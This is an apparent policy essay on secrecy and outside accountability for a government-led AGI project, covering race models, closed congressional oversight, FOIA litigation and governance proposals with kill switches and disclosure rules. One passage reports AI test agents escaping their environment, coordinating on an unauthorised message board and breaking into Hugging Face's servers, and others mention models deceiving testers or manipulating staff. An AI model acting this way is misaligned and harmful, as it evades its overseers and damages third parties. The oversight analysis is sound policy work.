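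*Superintelligence Strategy* also raises the possibility of leaving AI facilities open to sabotage on purpose, to reassure rivals. Mueller is sceptical, because nuclear powers remain vulnerable to one another mainly because missile defence is physically difficult, and very few of them chose to be vulnerable. The American AI industry is large, has many duplicate facilities and belongs to private companies, so the government would struggle to keep it vulnerable enough to reassure China. Leaving it exposed would also conflict with protecting it from attack, and Mueller lists concealment as one of several ways to protect it.

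Mueller also questions whether China would want to attack. It might prefer to let the United States build AGI first, steal the results and put them to better use. A secret American project would then face more spying but not necessarily more sabotage. He argues more broadly that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. He therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate the technology's military power. That advice is hard to reconcile with the US government's decision to call all AI "super intelligence".

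Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the theory of deterrence by sabotage against its critics but say that it needs "the right set of stabilizing measures". Such measures are hard to reconcile with deep secrecy, because a government cannot show that it is holding back without revealing something about its project. The theory is therefore a poor argument for a hidden programme, even if it correctly predicts how states would behave.

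### What rivals know and what citizens know

The models treat each team or state as a single decision-maker, with no voters, legislators or courts. They therefore cannot show what would happen if citizens learned that their government had accepted a two-in-three risk of disaster. Citizens might demand more tests, press for an agreement with the rival or insist on racing harder.

Public pressure for caution might not make the race safer either. If it forced the leader, with a capability of 0.9, to choose a safety level of 0.8, the more reckless rival at 0.3 could win. Pressure for an agreement binding both sides would avoid this problem, but the models do not represent how public debate might produce one. They also omit Aguirre's argument that the decision belongs to humanity as a whole.

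The models can show when it might be dangerous for a rival to learn a fact. They give some reason to hide a project's exact progress in a close and decisive race between bitter enemies, but no reason to hide that the project exists, because every state in the models already knows that it is in a race. They also don't show any harm from telling the public who makes the decisions or which legal limits apply, since a rival could seldom use those facts to speed up its work.

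Rendall and colleagues expect racing to encourage secrecy, making the risks harder to debate in public. Kokotajlo expects Chinese spies to get past that secrecy anyway. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat a world where espionage makes secrets impossible to keep as equivalent to one where both sides publish their capabilities. Rivals in such a world would already be reacting to each other's capabilities, so telling citizens the same facts would not increase the risk in the model.

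## What outsiders can learn about a classified AI project

Rival states can follow a secret project with satellites and spies, but citizens mostly depend on what the people running it choose to publish. In 2026 companies did most frontier AI work and published a good deal about it, which gives a baseline for judging what the public would no longer learn if that work were classified.

### What the public could read in 2026

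In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on why its safeguards had failed and what it would change. The same day METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own analysis. They found from about 1,300 transcripts that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) points out that the public had both accounts within about six weeks. The campaign group filed it to obtain records about the government's own AI programmes.

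A classified project could investigate such an attack just as thoroughly, but officials would decide whether anyone else read the results. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Newspapers reported the crash, but the public could not read a weapons-safety engineer's conclusion that one simple switch had prevented a catastrophe until 2013. How much outsiders learned would also depend on whom the agents attacked. Hugging Face could have reported a break-in no matter who caused it, though it might never have identified the culprit. If the agents had attacked another part of the same secret network, no outsider would have had anything to report.

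Even if METR's staff were cleared to read a classified project's transcripts, they would need permission to publish, and readers could not tell what officials had made them leave out.

Companies also publish system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a new model and the dangers they found. A classified project would probably write something similar for its own managers. It could also publish a summary, but it would have no customers to reassure and little obligation to publish under current law.

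More than 1,100 employees signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026. People with clearances sign lifelong secrecy agreements and must let officials review what they write about their work before they publish it. They could probably still sign a letter about an acknowledged project if it gave away no secrets. Staff of an unacknowledged project could not explain why their opinion was worth hearing. The nearest precedent for a letter from people with clearances is Szilard's petition of 1945.

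The government's dealings with AI companies were already harder to follow than the companies' own work. Under the president's order of June 2026, agencies use a classified process to set the threshold at which a model qualifies for government review. The review rules are not classified, but in August the White House declined to reveal them. According to Protect Democracy, an official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The group also says that a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to suspend two models worldwide within 90 minutes. One of them came back at first only for "trusted partners", whose names and qualifications the government did not publish. These are a plaintiff's allegations, but they illustrate how officials can withhold information from the public without classifying it.

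### Where AI laws stop

A law could force a project to disclose what its managers would rather hide, but most AI laws exempt defence and national security. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act leaves national security to the member states. It also exempts AI systems sold, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" by any organisation, including a private contractor. Because the exemption covers only exclusive use, a company that sells one system to both the public and an army must still follow the Act for its public sales. An American government project would probably fall outside the Act anyway, since most of the duties begin when a developer offers a product in the EU.

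The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which countries began signing in 2024, does not cover national defence at all (Article 3). Governments also need not apply it to activities that protect national security, but those activities must still comply with international law and respect "democratic institutions and processes". An intelligence agency building AGI in secret would arguably break that condition. A government could avoid this argument by giving the project to its defence ministry, and the convention has no court to enforce the condition.

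The US Office of Management and Budget's 2025 rules on federal agencies' use of AI exempt "national security systems", a legal category that includes computer systems for intelligence, weapons, military command and classified work. In October 2024, President Biden separately instructed national security agencies to list their "high impact" AI systems every year. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, notes that Biden made no provision for publishing the lists. The agencies' AI oversight staff did have to write annual reports and release unclassified versions as far as practicable.

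California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but none of them could force a federal laboratory to disclose anything. The US Constitution prevents states from regulating the federal government without its consent. States can usually apply general laws to federal contractors, unless those laws conflict with federal law or single out the government's suppliers. California's SB 53 goes out of its way to avoid a conflict:

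- It does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's federal contract.
- Developers may black out parts of their published documents to protect national security.
- Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out the lawful activities of the federal government.

A company with a classified contract would still have to publish a safety framework for its commercial models, but it could say nothing about a secret version that the contract forbade it to discuss.

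These exemptions permit secrecy without requiring it. A defence ministry could voluntarily publish everything the EU demands of a company, but it could stop at any time.

### Who may look inside

A project that is exempt from public rules may still face closed oversight, in which legislators, inspectors or judges examine it but may not tell the public what they learn. The Pentagon must notify the armed services committees and the defence appropriations subcommittees of both houses at least 30 days before it starts a special access programme. It must then report to them every year, except on waived programmes. Intelligence agencies must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities. The president may limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions to eight congressional leaders. Building AGI at home should not qualify, because covert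 action means secretly influencing events abroad.

Presidents have stretched such limits before. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration told only a few legislators that the NSA was monitoring some Americans' international communications without warrants. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote to the vice-president in July 2003 that he could not properly evaluate the programme, because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and the secrecy rules prevented him from consulting his staff. He kept a sealed copy in his committee's secure offices as a record. Under the same rules, a legislator would find an AI training run even harder to evaluate.

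Committee members can question officials in closed hearings and vote to cut off money, but they may not tell their constituents or most of their colleagues what they hear. The Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in debate, so a senator could reveal a secret project on the Senate floor, though other senators could then vote to expel that senator. The Senate's rules also allow its intelligence committee to vote to publish a secret. The president has five days to object, and if he does, the full Senate decides. The Senate appears never to have used this procedure to overrule a president.

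Inspectors general look for waste and abuse from inside each department, where they can find things that legislators would not know to ask about. But the defense secretary can cite national security to stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating a matter, and must then give Congress the reasons. The president can also dismiss inspectors general. In January 2025, President Trump fired about 17 at once, including the Pentagon's.

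Judges can review a secret programme only if someone brings a case, and people usually have to show that the programme has harmed them, which is difficult if they don't know what it does. The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege, which allows it to withhold evidence if disclosure would endanger national security. The head of the department makes a formal claim, and the judge decides whether disclosure poses a reasonable danger, sometimes without seeing the evidence. If the case cannot continue without the withheld evidence, the judge dismisses it.

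The Supreme Court set out this procedure in *United States v. Reynolds* in 1953. The widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash had sued the government, and the Air Force refused to hand over its accident report. The court upheld the refusal without reading the report. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and contained little or nothing about the secret equipment on board.

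### An opaque system inside an opaque institution

AI may weaken all these checks. In *The Double Black Box*, Deeks (2025) calls a national security agency that relies on AI a double black box, because outsiders cannot see into the agency and its own staff cannot see into the AI. Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former White House lawyer, explains in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* that officials may not fully understand how they reached a decision. Even an honest official might therefore be unable to answer a committee's questions.

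In a review of the book, Patel writes that government lawyers may be unable to trace the data behind an algorithm, especially if a contractor trained it. Legislators may not learn how much autonomy a weapon had when it failed, or that intelligence officers used AI to write an important report. Without this information, they may not know which incidents to investigate. Patel adds that legislators may not want to know, since both American parties see AI as the key to competing with China.

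Secrecy can also make decisions worse, because fewer people help to make them. An essay from the University of Virginia's Miller Center cites the Gulf of Tonkin incident in 1964, when President Johnson's White House gave a false account of a North Vietnamese attack on two American destroyers. Congress responded with an open-ended authorisation to use force in Vietnam, which it probably would not have passed if more legislators and officials had known the truth.

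The Pentagon may soon use an AI system that the public cannot inspect to help decide what the public may know. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that, if a trial succeeds, the system will become the authoritative reference for the Pentagon's original classification decisions, which specially designated officials have made until now. The Air Force has acknowledged that the current process often classifies too much and that the Pentagon has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. The software could release a lot of harmless information, or it could repeat the officials' mistakes faster.

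Deeks told an audience at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026 that Congress and the courts are the two main checks, but that both are imperfect and react after the fact. She wants Congress to pass a law that restricts high-risk national security uses of AI and bans AI from nuclear command and control. The executive would have to report to Congress on such uses, much as it already does for covert action. She also proposes a joint congressional committee on AI, an expert oversight board with access to secrets, and "radical transparency" from the executive about how it intends to use AI.

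Patel supports more reporting but doubts that these models fit AI well. Officials can notify Congress of a covert action because it is a separate event, but an AI system on a battlefield may run all day and make countless recommendations. Legislators might also lack the expertise to judge the reports, and "radical transparency" could turn out to be boilerplate.

The first of these objections is much weaker for a project to build AGI. A large training run has a start date, a budget and someone who approves it, so Congress could require a report on each one. Officials in a government-led project might even understand the model slightly better, because they could examine the training data instead of relying on a contractor's word. But they would still struggle to explain why the model behaved as it did, just as the companies that build frontier models do now.

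The expert board would also need protection from the president. Deeks suggests the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board as a possible model. In January 2025 Trump removed that board's three Democratic members, which left it without enough members to take formal decisions.

### The Intercept's lawsuit

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency and sue if the agency refuses. The Intercept, a news organisation, sued for the Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. It asked only for final, signed contracts, not drafts. Such documents matter because, as the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman argues in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), contracts are increasingly setting the rules for military AI in place of laws.

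In March 2026 The Intercept (2026) reported that OpenAI had released only snippets of its new Pentagon agreement. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) followed in September, about 14 months after the companies signed the original contracts and six months after OpenAI's February amendment. By then the government had handed over more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted.

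The pages showed a closer relationship than the official announcements had suggested. The Pentagon could brief the companies on its missions and plans, and the companies would advise it on strategy and forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now at the AI Now Institute, called this a conflict of interest. OpenAI also agreed to place engineers inside the armed forces, possibly at combat commands.

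The government blacked out much of what an overseer would most want to read. Officials withheld the entire "System Oversight" section of the February amendment. They also hid the descriptions of several products the Pentagon had added to its order, citing military secrecy and commercial confidentiality. The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' agreements on classified networks.

Officials released a document with a clause asking OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then hours later told The Intercept to disregard that confirmation. OpenAI and the Pentagon said that it was a draft and that the final contract contained no such language. They may be right, but outsiders cannot check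 because officials blacked out the whole clause in a later version.

The suit achieved this much partly because the Pentagon had announced the contracts, so reporters knew what to ask for. Other requests have produced less. For example, 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages* describes how an Air Force laboratory answered a request about a small AI contract with pages that were completely blacked out. Even published information can go unnoticed. In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, Poulson reports finding a $3.5 million contract that was visible in the federal procurement database only to users who logged in.

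If the government has not acknowledged an AGI project, reporters may not even get blacked-out pages. An agency can refuse to confirm or deny that it has any records, which lawyers call a "Glomar response" after the ship that the CIA used in the 1970s to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine.

### Is closed oversight enough?

Defenders of closed oversight have a serious case. A cleared committee can read the real test results, while the public would have to rely on leaks and press releases. The committee can question officials the same week, and those officials can answer frankly without giving information to a rival. Voters elect the committee's members, who control the project's funding, so the public has delegated its say to them. Defenders of the Manhattan Project's secrecy make the same argument.

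The Senate intelligence committee's study of how the CIA held and interrogated terrorism suspects shows what this system can achieve. The committee's staff examined more than six million pages of records that no journalist could have obtained, and concluded that the CIA had given Congress and the White House inaccurate accounts of the programme. But the committee approved its report more than three years after President Obama ended the programme in 2009, and did not publish a summary until December 2014, after a long dispute with the CIA over redactions.

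Overseers have a harder time stopping a programme while it is still running. In May 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the same committee, warned that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, a counter-terrorism law, but he could not say what the interpretation was. The warning had little effect until June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. A secret court had repeatedly approved the collection since 2006, normally after hearing only from the government. In May 2015 an ordinary appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise it, and Congress voted within weeks to end it.

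Wyden had the clearance, the expertise and a seat on the right committee, but he did not have a majority. A legislator in the minority normally tries to win a majority by persuading the public, which then puts pressure on other legislators. Legislators can't do this when oversight is closed, so closed oversight works well only when most of the overseers already object.

Some overseers also struggle to get the information. Senator Warren (2026), a member of the Armed Services Committee, which oversees the Pentagon, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth in July, two months after the Pentagon had announced its agreements for classified networks. She complained that it had given Congress no details of the contracts despite earlier requests, and asked for the full texts. A news organisation was also trying to get the contract terms through the courts. Warren is a critic of the administration, and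 the committee's leaders may have known more than she did.

A congressional committee can learn of a danger in an afternoon, but it usually can't act as quickly, because its main means of control is the budget, which Congress normally votes on once a year. If the decisive stage of an AGI project lasts only a few months, the project will already have received its money.

Expertise helps overseers judge whether staff followed the rules or a test was sound. It helps much less with the political decisions that Kokotajlo lists, because a dozen legislators in a secure room have no good way of finding out what people want.

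### What citizens think of military AI

People might well support a military AI project if they knew about it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. Respondents were asked about six military uses of AI, three involving lethal force and three not, and in each group the AI's role ranged from advising people to acting alone. Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as the AI gained more autonomy. In all nine countries, AI that kills without human control was the least popular use.

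Jungherr and colleagues found the public "conditionally permissive" about military uses of AI. People who expected AI to bring benefits were the most supportive, and people with hawkish views on foreign policy were also more supportive. Against the researchers' expectations, so were people who saw more risk in AI, possibly because they thought their country could not risk going without a dangerous technology. If so, publishing alarming test results might increase support for a government AGI project.

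The survey cannot show whether people would accept a secret AI project, because its six questions cover uses of AI and not secrecy, AGI or who should build it. Most people have little direct experience of military AI, so Jungherr and colleagues expect them to rely on their general feelings about AI and military force. Respondents also answered before the Pentagon broke with Anthropic in late February, and some in China may have been careful about what they told a pollster.

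Someone can approve of AI that helps an officer plan supplies and still be furious that officials built AGI in secret. Researchers could test how secrecy affects public support by describing the same project to two groups, telling one that Congress had debated it openly and the other that only eight legislators knew about it.

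## Proposals for a government project that outsiders can check

Several writers have proposed AGI projects that would protect their model weights but still be accountable to someone other than their managers. The proposals differ on who learns what the project is doing, who can stop it, and why its leaders would keep obeying the rules once they controlled a very powerful system.

### A board that can refuse

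In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) sets out a detailed plan for an American project but takes no position on whether the government should start one. She announces four priorities but lists only three: the project should keep assessing how hard it is to control systems smarter than people, stay able to abandon the race if control proves too hard, and plan from the start for a world that has AGI. Her seven safety features cover reporting, pauses, a governing board, audits, intelligence on rivals, ways to verify treaties, and limits on using AI to speed up research.

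Congress would create the board by law, with civilian technical experts as its members. Engineers would have to convince a supermajority of the board that a system was safe before the main training run, before further training, before staff used the model inside the project, and before it got access to more data, machines or computing power. Few existing bodies have that much authority. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees safety at American nuclear weapons sites, but the Department of Energy can reject its recommendations as long as it responds to them.

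Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run through a senior colleague on duty, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. A halt of more than about an hour would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would make the final decision. The president could order a halt too. Hastings-Woodhouse compares the staff's power with the rule in Toyota's factories that any worker on the line can stop production. She admits that a saboteur could abuse this power, but thinks the need for senior approval would limit the damage.

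This plan keeps almost all information inside the project. Engineers report to the board, to officials chosen by the executive branch, and to two internal teams, one that audits the project and one that estimates the risk of catastrophe. The public would learn most from an inspector general, possibly one appointed just for this project. Under existing law, the Pentagon's inspector general reports to Congress twice a year, and the reports become public within 60 days, except for anything that would threaten national security.

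The plan depends on a president who respects the board. President Trump or a successor could dismiss its members, as Trump has dismissed other overseers. Requiring a positive vote at each checkpoint helps, because a president who removed the board's members would leave nobody able to approve the next step. But the president could replace them with people who would always vote yes, unless the Senate refused to confirm them. Hastings-Woodhouse wants plans for dealing with a coup by people inside the project, but her report doesn't cover the wider danger of concentrated power.

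### The Apollo alternative

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, reject the secret military model. Chessen is a former diplomat now at RAND, and Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They want a public, civilian programme like the Apollo programme because they think people will use AI only if they trust it. Secret, militarised development, they argue, is the surest way to make people suspicious. They cite nuclear power, which lost public trust partly because people associated it with weapons, although by their count it has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years.

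Their programme would have seven aims:

- spread AI through the economy
- build civilian applications such as health care
- fund alternatives to today's technical methods
- research safety and security
- assemble national data
- expand the electricity supply
- use diplomacy to avoid a militarised race with China

Most of these proposals concern the benefits of AI, and few concern control of the most powerful system. Chessen and Martell do not name anyone who could stop the project. They also want to protect expensive models from theft, so some of the work would still be secret.

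Apollo shows how outsiders can check a public programme. In January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test. Congress held public hearings within weeks, and Senator Walter Mondale used them to reveal an earlier, unpublished review that criticised the company building the spacecraft. But this openness did not cover all of the government's work in space. At the time of the moon landings, the National Reconnaissance Office was running a fleet of spy satellites, and the government did not admit that the office existed until 1992. An open AGI programme could likewise run alongside a secret military one.

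### Open Global Investment

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would leave AGI with companies but let people and governments anywhere own shares in them. In his fullest example, a single American corporation sells shares to anyone, including rival governments, which might each own up to 20 per cent. The US government sets safety rules and can halt development of more advanced models until the company meets them. In return, it promises not to nationalise the company. This would not strictly be a government-led project, because the state could stop the work but would not acquire the model. Bostrom is neutral on whether there should be one such company or several.

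He relies on property law and self-interest to keep the rules in force. Politicians and investors who owned shares would lose money if a government seized the company, so they would have a reason to resist. The company could also put data centres abroad and give several countries joint power to shut them down. Each country would regularly send the data centres a signed message, and the machines would run only while enough of these messages arrived, so no country could shut them down alone.

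Bostrom argues that global share ownership would be fairer than a nationalised American project, which would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's people. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one person has everything. He puts it at about 0.96 for the national project, even if every American had an equal stake, and at 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership, so both would be extremely unequal. Owning shares may also give little control. Bostrom suggests that some shares could carry 1,000 votes each and others only one. If founders held 1 per cent of the shares, all with 1,000 votes, and every other share had one vote, the founders would have 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom says that his numbers are illustrative and that voting rights should ideally be spread widely.

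A listed company normally has to disclose a good deal to its investors, which should help outsiders check it. But Bostrom thinks disclosure rules are one reason leading AI companies have stayed private. He suggests American regulators could waive some of the rules, or the company could minimise its disclosure requirements by listing its shares in the Cayman Islands or Bermuda. Either step might attract more companies to his model, but would remove much of the model's advantage over a secret project.

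He compares his model with three others, including one based on CERN, the European physics laboratory that its member states run jointly, and one based on Intelsat, an international consortium that built a satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better precedent because AGI's main uses will probably be commercial.

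| Model | Who would control it | Main attraction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | One government | It could move quickly | It excludes most of the world and puts the security state in charge |
| CERN | Member governments, jointly | Major powers might find it fairer | It would be slow to set up, and staff from many countries would make spying hard to prevent |
| Intelsat | Member governments, with votes roughly in line with investment | It combines official backing with a financial return | It needs a treaty and a lot of public money |
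| Open Global Investment | Shareholders, under the host government's rules | It uses existing law and private money | The host government might seize it or restrict foreigners' access |

None of the four would prevent rival projects. The Soviet Union and its allies answered Intelsat with a network of their own.

### Sharing a project with allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and AI companies. In his own judgement, it ranks above both a private project and a purely national one on five of seven criteria, including legitimacy and safety, but second on security and last on feasibility.

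The United States would host the data centres, run their security and probably make the final decisions. Its partners would be consulted and could leave. People in member countries could use the finished model online, or licensed organisations in each country could hold a copy under supervision. Belfield expects a project this expensive to cause public debate in several countries, because allies and companies would not invest without knowing the terms. The managers would also have to tell their partners when a training run was due, how long it would last and how much computing power it would use, which would make runs harder to hide.

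Allies can keep secrets from their own citizens, though. Britain and the United States signed the agreement behind today's Five Eyes intelligence alliance in 1946 and did not publish it until 2010. An ally's right to leave the project is also a weak check once the United States has the trained model and the machines that run it.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes stronger powers for the partners. The nine founding members would be the English-speaking Five Eyes countries and four countries important to the chip industry (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or which principles to train it on, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.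 Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and the leaders of all nine would have access to kill switches in the data centres.

The two-thirds vote may not limit the United States as much as it seems to. Companies could buy some of the remaining 23 per cent of the shares but would get no votes. If they bought all 23 per cent, and only countries' shares counted, the United States would hold about 68 per cent of the votes (52 ÷ 77), enough to reach two-thirds alone. The only formal limit on it would then be the need for five other founders to agree.

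The draft treaty does not require the project to publish its test results, so governments would check one another, and citizens would have to rely on their governments. Countries outside the project could buy access to some of its models if they agreed not to train frontier models themselves. Forethought warns that the first AGI project might in effect become a world government, so it wants any arrangement to be temporary. The draft treaty, however, calls for a permanent arrangement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. By then the kill switches might no longer be an effective check, because they work only while the AI depends on the data centres that contain them.

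### Rules that could fit any project

Whichever design a government chose, Congress could require the project to disclose what its systems can do. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that engineers report on their models every quarter, after each set increase in computing power (adjusted for better methods), and whenever a model shows an ability on a fixed list. Congress could also require a short public version of these reports. It would have to write the disclosure duty into law, because most existing AI laws exempt defence work. The four headings that Charnock and colleagues suggest for companies would also suit a state project: capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance.

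Governments can publish a measure of a weapon's power without revealing how it works. In 2010, for example, the United States announced that it had 5,113 nuclear warheads in its stockpile. AI capabilities are harder to measure, and a project could avoid awkward announcements by setting vague thresholds for when it must make them. The law would therefore have to name the tests, and someone other than the project's managers would have to run them.

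Outside evaluators with security clearances could do that. Hastings-Woodhouse names METR and Redwood Research as possible sources of experts for the board, but does not propose giving outsiders a right to publish their findings. Congress could create one. Officials would have 30 days to object to particular passages, an independent panel would settle disputes, and the rest would be published automatically, with a count of the passages removed. The panel could withhold the details of how a model had deceived its testers. Without those details, a rival could do little with the statement that the model had done so and that nobody knew how to stop it, though officials might still argue that any warning shows a rival where the project is weak.

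Staff need a way to object before an evaluator arrives. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes copying the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process, in which a panel of three, ideally with no one from the employee's chain of command, reviews an employee's technical objection. Employees could stay anonymous by objecting through a representative, and they could appeal. Current law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but such a danger is hard to prove when experts disagree so widely about AI. One proposal she cites would protect anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

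These objections would still stay inside the project, but Congress could require managers to send unresolved ones to its cleared committees and to publish the number each year. This would add little to the risk from spies or disgruntled staff, since nobody without a clearance would see the objections themselves.

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) discuss confidence-building measures between states, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting weapons. They think it may be too early for AI arms control because governments are still working out their own policies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to limit the scale of AI training and verify compliance by tracking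 chips. Tracking chips would also make a secret project harder to start.

Smaller steps would need less agreement. Belfield suggests showing rivals redacted risk assessments and test results. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that if the United States paused because of an imminent catastrophic risk, it should tell China, ideally with evidence that China could verify. The two countries could also develop verification methods together, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1988 when they tested ways to measure underground nuclear explosions.

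The main difficulty is proving compliance. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors could measure neutrons from the warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a forbidden computation in a data centre leaves no such physical trace. Even so, a government that has shown China a test result has lost its main reason for hiding it from its own citizens.

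### A tenfold speed-up in a classified consortium

Suppose the Pentagon runs a classified consortium of three AI companies, and its newest system lets research teams do ten weeks' work in one. The project could divide its information as follows.

| Subject | Publish at once | Publish after a delay | Withhold, because it would help a thief or rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | The managing agency, member companies and total budget | A breakdown of spending | Names of most staff; details of the sites |
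| Abilities | The thresholds that the project must report | That the system has passed the tenfold threshold | The exact speed-up and how fast it is rising |
| Risks | That evaluators found a serious fault, and whether work has stopped | How the safeguard failed, once engineers have fixed it | Ways to defeat safeguards still in use |
| Decisions | Who can start or stop training, and whom the system must obey | How the board voted, and why | The intelligence that the board saw |
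| Technology | Nothing | Safety methods that don't make models more capable | Weights, code, training methods and details of the defences |

A consortium of three leading companies would be hard to hide from a foreign intelligence service, so announcing the project would probably not reveal its existence to China. This weakens the objection, which supporters of secrecy would raise, that an announcement would prompt China to race or attack. The objection is stronger for a small project inside one company, which rivals might not detect.

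The hardest question is when to disclose the tenfold result. Rivals would learn that the feat is possible and that the consortium may be close to AGI, and the race models best support secrecy about exact progress when the race is close. Cleared legislators and evaluators should therefore learn of the result at once, and the public perhaps 30 days later. In those 30 days, with research moving ten times faster, the consortium could do about ten months' work at the old pace. If the public had to wait for an inspector general's report, the delay could reach eight months, enough for more than six years' work. These amounts of work are upper limits, since experiments still need chips and time to run.

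The consortium could solve this problem by waiting until the announcement to use the system to build its successor. The pause would also give its staff time to check the work. Hastings-Woodhouse estimates that a 30-fold speed-up could require at least 30 times as many hours of human review, and wants a firm limit on how far AI may accelerate research. Officials would object that a month's pause could lose the race. The delay would matter little if China were a year or more behind but would be serious if it were only weeks behind, though leaders are also most tempted to skip tests when the race is that close.

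The project could disclose faults as software security researchers do, commonly giving a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Some faults in an AI system may take much longer to fix or have no known fix. In those cases, officials could keep the details secret, but the public should still know that the fault exists and whether the project is continuing despite it.

The rules a system follows when making decisions are the easiest to publish, and Anthropic already publishes Claude's constitution. A system that is safe only while nobody knows its rules is probably not safe enough to use. An enemy who knew whom the system obeys could try to impersonate that person, but passwords and other security checks should prevent this. Those can stay secret even if the rules are public.

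Defenders of secrecy are mostly right about the technology, since citizens can debate the project without knowing the technical details. But if those details are secret, outside scientists could not test the project's safety claims themselves and would have to rely on the evaluators with security clearances.

Officials also argue that a rival can work out a secret by combining individually harmless facts. A breakdown of spending, for example, might help China estimate how many chips the consortium has. This is a fair reason to delay publishing a particular figure. But the project's managers could use it to justify almost any secrecy if they alone decided when it applied, so the law would have to list what they must publish and let the independent panel rule on exceptions.
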